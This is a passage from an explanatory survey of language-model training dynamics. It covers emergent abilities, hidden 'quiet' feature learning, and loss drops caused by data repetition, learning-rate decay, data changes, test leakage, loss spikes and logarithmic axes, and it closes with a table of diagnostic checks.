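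The method assumes that tokens rely on the same skill if their losses change at the same time and in the same direction. It also assumes that a skill corresponds to a straight direction in the space of weights, though Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that one direction may mix several concepts. They consider a further assumption behind the curvature correction unlikely to be correct, but leaving the correction out changed the arithmetic results only slightly. The method needs many saved copies of the model and a lot of computation, so they have tried it only on small models. The results are good evidence that an average can hide sudden changes, but they do not show that most learning in large models is sudden.

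### Learning while the loss is flat

A loss curve can also hide learning on a single task, where there are no other tasks to average over. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 18,000 training runs of transformers on ten tasks, such as binary addition and searching a graph. No run repeated its training examples. On six of the tasks, the best held-out loss for a given amount of computing power hardly improved over a wide range of computing power, then fell rapidly.

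Probes showed that the networks had learned intermediate steps before the loss fell. When the task was addition, for example, the probes could read the carry for the early digits. Naidu and colleagues call these learned steps "quiet features" because, as in the two-weight example, they do not lower the loss until the network can also do the rest of the calculation.

To check that the network used the carry, the researchers erased it from the activations. Test accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on 16-bit numbers and by 75 on 64-bit ones. Erasing another quiet feature, the next bit of the first number, did not change test accuracy on 16-bit numbers but lowered it by 93 points on 32-bit ones.

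### Abilities that seem to appear at a certain size

If networks learn rare skills late, a small model may lack an ability that a larger one has. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from small models would not predict it. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it.

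| Task | Model | Weights when scores rose above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion |

GPT-3's developers suggested that its design, or next-token prediction itself, might explain its poor result on Word in Context. PaLM later succeeded on the task without a major change to either. But Wei and colleagues stress that no ability depends on a fixed model size, since better data or training can produce it in smaller models.

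Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. As Hong and Hong summarise the argument, the probability of a correct answer can rise smoothly while an all-or-nothing score jumps. Suppose the accuracy on each digit of a five-digit answer rises in even steps from 30 to 50, 70 and 90 per cent. If errors are independent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.2 to 3, 17 and 59 per cent. When Schaeffer's team scored the same models with continuous measures, they found mostly smooth improvement, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

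Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this effect. On six of their tasks, the probability that small models assigned to the correct answers rose with model size, even while their scores stayed near chance. They argued that strict scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only picks from a few options. But a multiple-choice score also ignores any improvement that doesn't change the model's first choice, which weakens their argument.

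*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites another objection, by Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed new abilities to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt, combined. If they are right, a single improvement in learning from examples could raise scores on many tests at once.

### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested saved copies on 12 benchmarks. Copies with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two versions of a set of maths problems), scores stayed at the level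 of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The scores then rose gradually.

To answer Schaeffer and colleagues, Du and colleagues also used continuous measures on the two exams. The probability of the correct option stayed flat while loss was above the same threshold and rose once loss fell below it. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier. But a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 gets a Brier score of 0.75, and no model did better than that until its loss fell below the threshold. The early improvement therefore came from models becoming less confident in wrong answers.

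This is good evidence that the jump on those exams does not come from all-or-nothing scoring, but two doubts remain. Du and colleagues did not report continuous measures for the maths problems, where a partly correct solution still scores zero. A model can also fail a multiple-choice exam because it doesn't understand the format, so the threshold may mark where models learned to answer with a letter rather than where they acquired the knowledge. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) avoids exam formats by using an artificial recall task. Models of different sizes again acquired each ability at about the same held-out loss, except that the smallest acquired one ability at a slightly higher loss.

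### Variation between training runs

Most of these comparisons use one training run per model size. But a run's result also depends on its random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose fairly gradually with size.

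This explains how a gradual trend can look like a jump. Suppose the chance of success at four successive sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. A researcher who trains one network of each size could easily see two failures, then two successes, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. The experiment also had a real threshold, since no run with fewer than three layers succeeded. Some three-layer runs did succeed, but success became typical only at considerably larger sizes.

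The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the highest loss on any digit of the answer. So Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation does not cover this case, and neither does the idea that each ability appears at one fixed size.

Training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models. They replaced some of the last layers with random weights and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 10 per cent of the mixture was MMLU, the runs with half a billion weights split into two groups. One scored near zero because it did not answer in the required format, and the other scored 25 per cent (chance) or more. All the runs with 1.5 billion weights scored around chance or better. The losses on MMLU answers also formed separate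 groups, but the training losses formed a single smooth distribution, so the average loss did not show which runs had learned the format.

Full pretraining may be more consistent than this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across random seeds, although some runs differed substantially.

### Forecasting from a small fall in loss

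A fall of 0.001 bits per token in average loss can come from very different changes. The loss may have fallen by 0.001 bits on every token, or by 4 bits on one token in 4,000. It may also have risen on some tokens and fallen by a larger total on others. We can expect the model to compress similar text slightly better, but we can't tell from the average alone whether it has learned something new.

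Loss predicts benchmark scores best when the models share a tokenizer and training data, and when the ability has already begun to appear. For Du and colleagues' models, the correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.96 to −0.99 on the eight benchmarks that improved from the start, and from −0.83 to −0.90 on the four that improved only once loss fell below a threshold. These correlations overstate how well loss predicts scores, because both change steadily over a training run.

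A threshold can be combined with a scaling law to estimate the size at which an ability will appear. If the amount of data is fixed, the loss is L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the lowest loss that a larger model could reach and N₀ is a constant. Setting L(N) equal to the threshold η gives

N = N₀ / (η − L∞)^(1/α)

Researchers have to know the threshold η, but Du and colleagues found theirs by training models past it. They also note that the value depends on the tokenizer and the training text, so 2.2 is not a threshold for other models.

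There are two ways to get some warning without training a model past the threshold. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would help with prediction in the training text, since their theory implies that networks learn common skills first. This would need a list of the relevant skills, which does not exist for ordinary language. The other method, from Snell and colleagues (2024), has some experimental support. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual, and measured how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. From that trend they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability without fine-tuning.

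## Loss drops that do not mark generalisation

Loss can also fall suddenly when a network has learned nothing new that applies to unseen text. The network may be training on the same examples again, developers may have changed the learning rate or the training text, or the loss may be recovering from a brief rise. These falls can look alike on a graph of training loss, so researchers need the loss on held-out text and a record of the run's settings to tell them apart.

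### The epoch staircase

*Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (Howard and Whitaker, 2023) describes fine-tuning a language model on multiple-choice science questions, with three passes through the same questions. The training loss dropped suddenly at each boundary between epochs, from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first epoch and from 0.5 to under 0.2 after the second.

We would expect this loss curve if the network memorises a question after training on it once. Every question in the first epoch is new, and every question in the second has appeared exactly once before, so the loss falls at the boundary and then stays fairly level. It falls again when the third epoch begins, because the network has by then trained on every question twice.

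Howard and Whitaker first suspected a software bug. In one common bug, the program keeps updating the weights while it measures held-out loss, so the network learns the held-out examples and suddenly seems much better. But another developer saw the same steps in the loss with a separately written training program. Others saw them both when they trained all the network's weights and when they trained only a small added set.

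The most convincing test varied the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent. The network saw the questions in the same order in each of two epochs, and the learning rate rose and then fell within each epoch. If the network was memorising questions, it should have best remembered the ones it saw at a high learning rate. In the second epoch, the training loss stayed high at first, fell sharply when training reached those questions, and rose again towards the end. A fault in measuring the loss would be unlikely to follow the previous epoch's learning rate.

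Held-out loss rose during the sudden drop in training loss. Howard and Whitaker explain that the network had become more confident without becoming more accurate, so its mistakes added more to the loss. In another run, held-out loss rose in the third epoch while the ranking of answers to held-out questions kept improving. A rise in held-out loss can therefore reflect misplaced confidence rather than reduced ability.

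A companion report, Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, adds a control with Llama-2-7B. Three epochs of 5,000 examples produced the steps in the loss, but one epoch of 15,000 examples did not. Both runs processed the same number of examples, so the repetition must have caused the steps.

### How repetition affects predictions of new text

Repeated text can still teach a network something general. To measure how much, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* compares repeated tokens with fresh ones:

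value of a repeated token = (F − U) / (D − U)

Here U is the number of unique tokens, D is the total including repeats, and F is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same held-out loss in a single pass. If two epochs over 1 billion tokens give the same held-out loss as one pass over 1.9 billion, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

In the experiments, tokens in the second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per weight, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300 per weight.

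When networks were trained repeatedly on 1 billion unique tokens, held-out loss began to rise after about 15 epochs for one with 127 million weights and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. The rise can be large when there is little text. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports that held-out loss rose from 4.89 near the fifth epoch to 7.61 by the thirty-second for a network trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Training settings also affect how many epochs are useful. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* reports that adjusting the batch size raised that number from 8 to 20 for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

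Repeating only part of the training data can also raise held-out loss. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) took 10 per cent of the training tokens from a small repeated pool and the rest from fresh documents. They kept that share fixed and varied the size of the pool and the number of repeats. Held-out loss was usually highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0 to 4.2 per cent above the loss without repetition. For a network with 344 million weights, it was highest at about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens.

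Such small increases in loss can amount to a lot of wasted computing power, because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. Chudnovsky and colleagues estimate that the 344-million-weight network did no better than one trained without repetition using two-thirds as much computing power. The estimate depends on a scaling law fitted to only six runs. They also cite earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues that linked damage from repetition to weaker induction heads, so repetition may weaken a network's general ability to copy patterns as well as raise its average loss.

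Comparing the loss on training text and held-out text can mislead. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, repeating each portion of the data several times in a row almost closed the gap between the two losses. But it also raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the repeats across epochs. The gap probably narrowed because the networks had forgotten much of the earlier text.

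### Lowering the learning rate

Many developers use a learning-rate schedule called warmup-stable-decay. The rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls towards zero in roughly the last 10 to 20 per cent. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase and then steeply during the decay.

A single weight, w, shows why. Let the loss be 5w², which describes a narrow valley with its floor at w = 0. The gradient is 10w. Each batch is only a sample of the text, so suppose it adds a random error of +1 or −1 to the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1,

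new w = w − 0.1 × (10w ± 1) = ±0.1

The weight keeps landing on one side of the valley or the other, and the loss stays at 0.05 however long training continues. If the learning rate drops to 0.01, the update becomes 0.9w ± 0.01. The average loss then falls to about 0.008 within ten steps and settles near 0.003. It falls because smaller steps let the weight stay closer to the valley floor, which has not moved.

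Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, extend this picture to a network with many weights. They compare the loss to a steep valley with a river running gently downhill along its floor. A high learning rate moves the network quickly along the river but keeps it bouncing between the slopes. Under their assumptions, the extra loss from bouncing is proportional to the learning rate, so lowering the rate reduces this extra loss and reveals progress the network has already made.

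Wen and colleagues tested this with a GPT-2 network trained on 20 billion tokens. One copy continued for 5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, and another continued with a falling rate. They then measured the loss along a straight line from the starting weights to each copy's final weights. The loss fell and rose again on the way to the constant-rate copy, as it would between opposite slopes of a valley, but fell smoothly on the way to the other copy.

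The drop doesn't require any change in the training text. In a network with 210 million weights described in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), training and held-out losses both fell sharply as the learning rate fell, while the mixture of text stayed the same. A schedule that lowered the rate gradually gave almost the same final loss. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) reproduces the sudden drop in a theory of simple bowl-shaped losses that doesn't involve language.

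The size of the effect varies. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compared constant and falling learning rates. Decaying the rate to zero by the end of the run lowered held-out loss by 0.071 in a model with 1 billion weights and by 0.113 in one with 8 billion. In a smaller comparison, *IMU-1* (2026) reports a training loss of 3.188 without decay and 3.125 with decay over the last 20 per cent of the run. With decay over only the last 10 per cent, the loss was 3.234, higher than without decay.

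Held-out loss also falls, so the network does predict new text better after the learning rate decays, and some benchmark scores rise. But the drop does not show that the network learned a new rule at that point. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented cities, some where almost everyone had the same name and others where names varied. Decay helped most with the varied cities and made predictions slightly worse for the uniform ones. This suggests that decay mainly improved the probabilities of uncertain tokens rather than knowledge of fixed facts, although the correlation was modest (0.39).

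The advantage may also disappear after further training. When Yano and colleagues fine-tuned their models to follow instructions, the constant-rate models scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher than the best models trained with decay.

### Changes in the text, and leaked test passages

Training loss depends on the text the network is trained on. Suppose its loss is 3 nats per token on essays and 1 on computer code. If developers raise the share of code from 20 to 50 per cent, average training loss falls from 2.6 to 2.0 before the network has learned anything from the new mixture. Its loss on a fixed set of held-out essays stays the same. But loss on a mixed held-out set also falls if the developers change its proportions in the same way.

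Developers often change the data and the learning rate together. *MiniLingua* (2025), a report on a small model for European languages, attributes a sharp drop in loss in the last 10 per cent of pretraining to a larger share of high-quality text. But the learning rate fell to zero over the same period, which could have caused a drop by itself. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes using better text during the decay as a key feature of this schedule. To separate the two causes, researchers can run the decay on the old mixture and, in a second run, train on the new mixture at a constant rate.

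Training on duplicated text can lower training loss while raising held-out loss. If a network's average training loss is 3 nats and it memorises a tenth of its training tokens, bringing their loss almost to zero, the average falls to about 2.7. But Chudnovsky and colleagues found that repeating a tenth of the tokens made predictions of new text worse.

Held-out loss is also misleading if the training data contain the test text. Suppose 2 per cent of the test passages have leaked, and memorising them lowers their loss from 3 nats to 0.1. The average then falls by 0.058 nats, almost as much as it fell with learning-rate decay in Yano and colleagues' smaller model. The fall is sudden if the leaked passages appear close together in training.

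*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* removes training passages that exactly match a test passage, to guard against leaks. This misses paraphrases and near-duplicates, which Chudnovsky and colleagues say remain even after aggressive deduplication. A stronger check uses text written after the training data ended, as the study of memorised books did with recent novels.

### Recovery from a loss spike

A loss spike is a steep rise in loss, usually followed by a fall. If a graph begins near the top of the spike, the recovery can look like a breakthrough. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can reduce benchmark scores almost to the level of guessing.

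The two-weight model used earlier to explain plateaus can also produce a spike. Its loss is ½(1 − ab)², so every pair of weights with ab = 1 lies on the floor of a valley. The valley's steepness there is a² + b². If the learning rate times the steepness exceeds 2, each step overshoots the floor and lands higher on the other side. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with a learning rate of 0.95, so the steepness limit is 2 / 0.95 = 2.11. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, but the overshooting moves the weights to a flatter part of the valley, where they settle at a steepness of 2.01.

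A similar problem can arise with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent that adjusts each weight's step size to its recent gradients. When gradients have been small for a while, Adam takes larger steps, which may overshoot. The loss then jumps and the gradients grow, so Adam shortens its steps and the loss falls again. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports seven spikes in a transformer with about 10 million weights. A stability measure based on this mechanism stayed above its threshold before each spike.

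The cause of spikes in large models is less clear. The loss of PaLM, Google's model with 540 billion weights, spiked roughly 20 times. According to *COPUS* (2026), PaLM's developers restarted each time from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch that had triggered the spike. But *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) notes that the same batches did not cause spikes when the developers trained on them from other saved copies of the model, so the text alone was not responsible.

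Loss spikes can also come late in training, when a recovery is easier to mistake for a new ability. In the *K2-V2* (2025) run, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that only 52 per cent of spikes came that early for a comparable model with 32 billion weights.

Researchers can identify a recovery by extending the trend from before the spike and checking whether the loss has merely returned to it. Full recovery may take time. When Wen and colleagues began lowering the learning rate immediately after a spike, the final held-out loss was 0.02 higher than in a run that avoided this.

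### Logarithmic time axes

Some drops look sudden only because the graph has a logarithmic time axis, which gives equal space to every tenfold increase in training steps. If the axis runs from 1 to 1,000,000 steps, a gradual decline over the last 900,000 steps takes up only a sixth of the axis.

Suppose the loss falls at a constant rate from 3.0 to 2.0 over a million steps. On a linear step axis, the curve is a straight line. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, the loss is still 2.99 two-thirds of the way across and 2.90 five-sixths of the way across, then appears to drop sharply to 2.0 at the right-hand edge.

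The best-known example of grokking shows the same effect. The network's held-out accuracy rose between about step 100,000 and step 1,000,000. That interval takes up a sixth of the graph's logarithmic axis but would take up nine-tenths of a linear one. The long delay after memorisation is real, but the rise was much less abrupt than it looks on the logarithmic graph.

An ordinary axis has the opposite fault. It squeezes early changes together, so features such as the early bump from induction heads are easy to miss. Comparing how much the loss falls per step before, during and after a suspected drop avoids both problems.

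### Checks for each kind of drop

The table lists the misleading drops first. The four rows from grokking onwards describe drops that do mark generalisation, although the last row applies only to people in the training data.

| Kind of drop | Training loss | Held-out loss | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch staircase | Falls at the start of each new epoch | No matching step; may rise | Train on the same number of examples without repeats |
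| Lower learning rate | Falls as the rate falls | Falls too | Continue a copy at the old rate |
| Easier or more repetitive text | Falls at the switch | Does not change at the switch if the test text is fixed | Measure each kind of text separately |
| Duplicated text | Falls as the network memorises the copies | Often rises | Leave the duplicates out of the average |
| Leaked test text | May hardly change | Falls on the leaked passages | Test on text written after the training data ended |
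| Weight updates during testing | May fall after a test | Falls on the test examples | Compare the weights before and after testing |
| Recovery from a spike | Rises, then returns towards its old trend | Usually does the same | Extend the trend from before the spike |
| Logarithmic time axis | Falls gradually | Falls gradually | Calculate the fall per step |
| Grokking | Already near zero | Falls long after training loss | Test every held-out entry in the table of sums |
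| Induction heads | Falls faster for a short period | Falls too in single-pass training | Test copying on repeated random tokens |
| Grammar in a masked-word model | Falls steeply | Accuracy on new sentence pairs rises | Suppress the attention pattern during training |
| Recall of facts in new wordings | Falls after a plateau | Falls for familiar people; rises for unknown ones | Test new wordings and new people separately |
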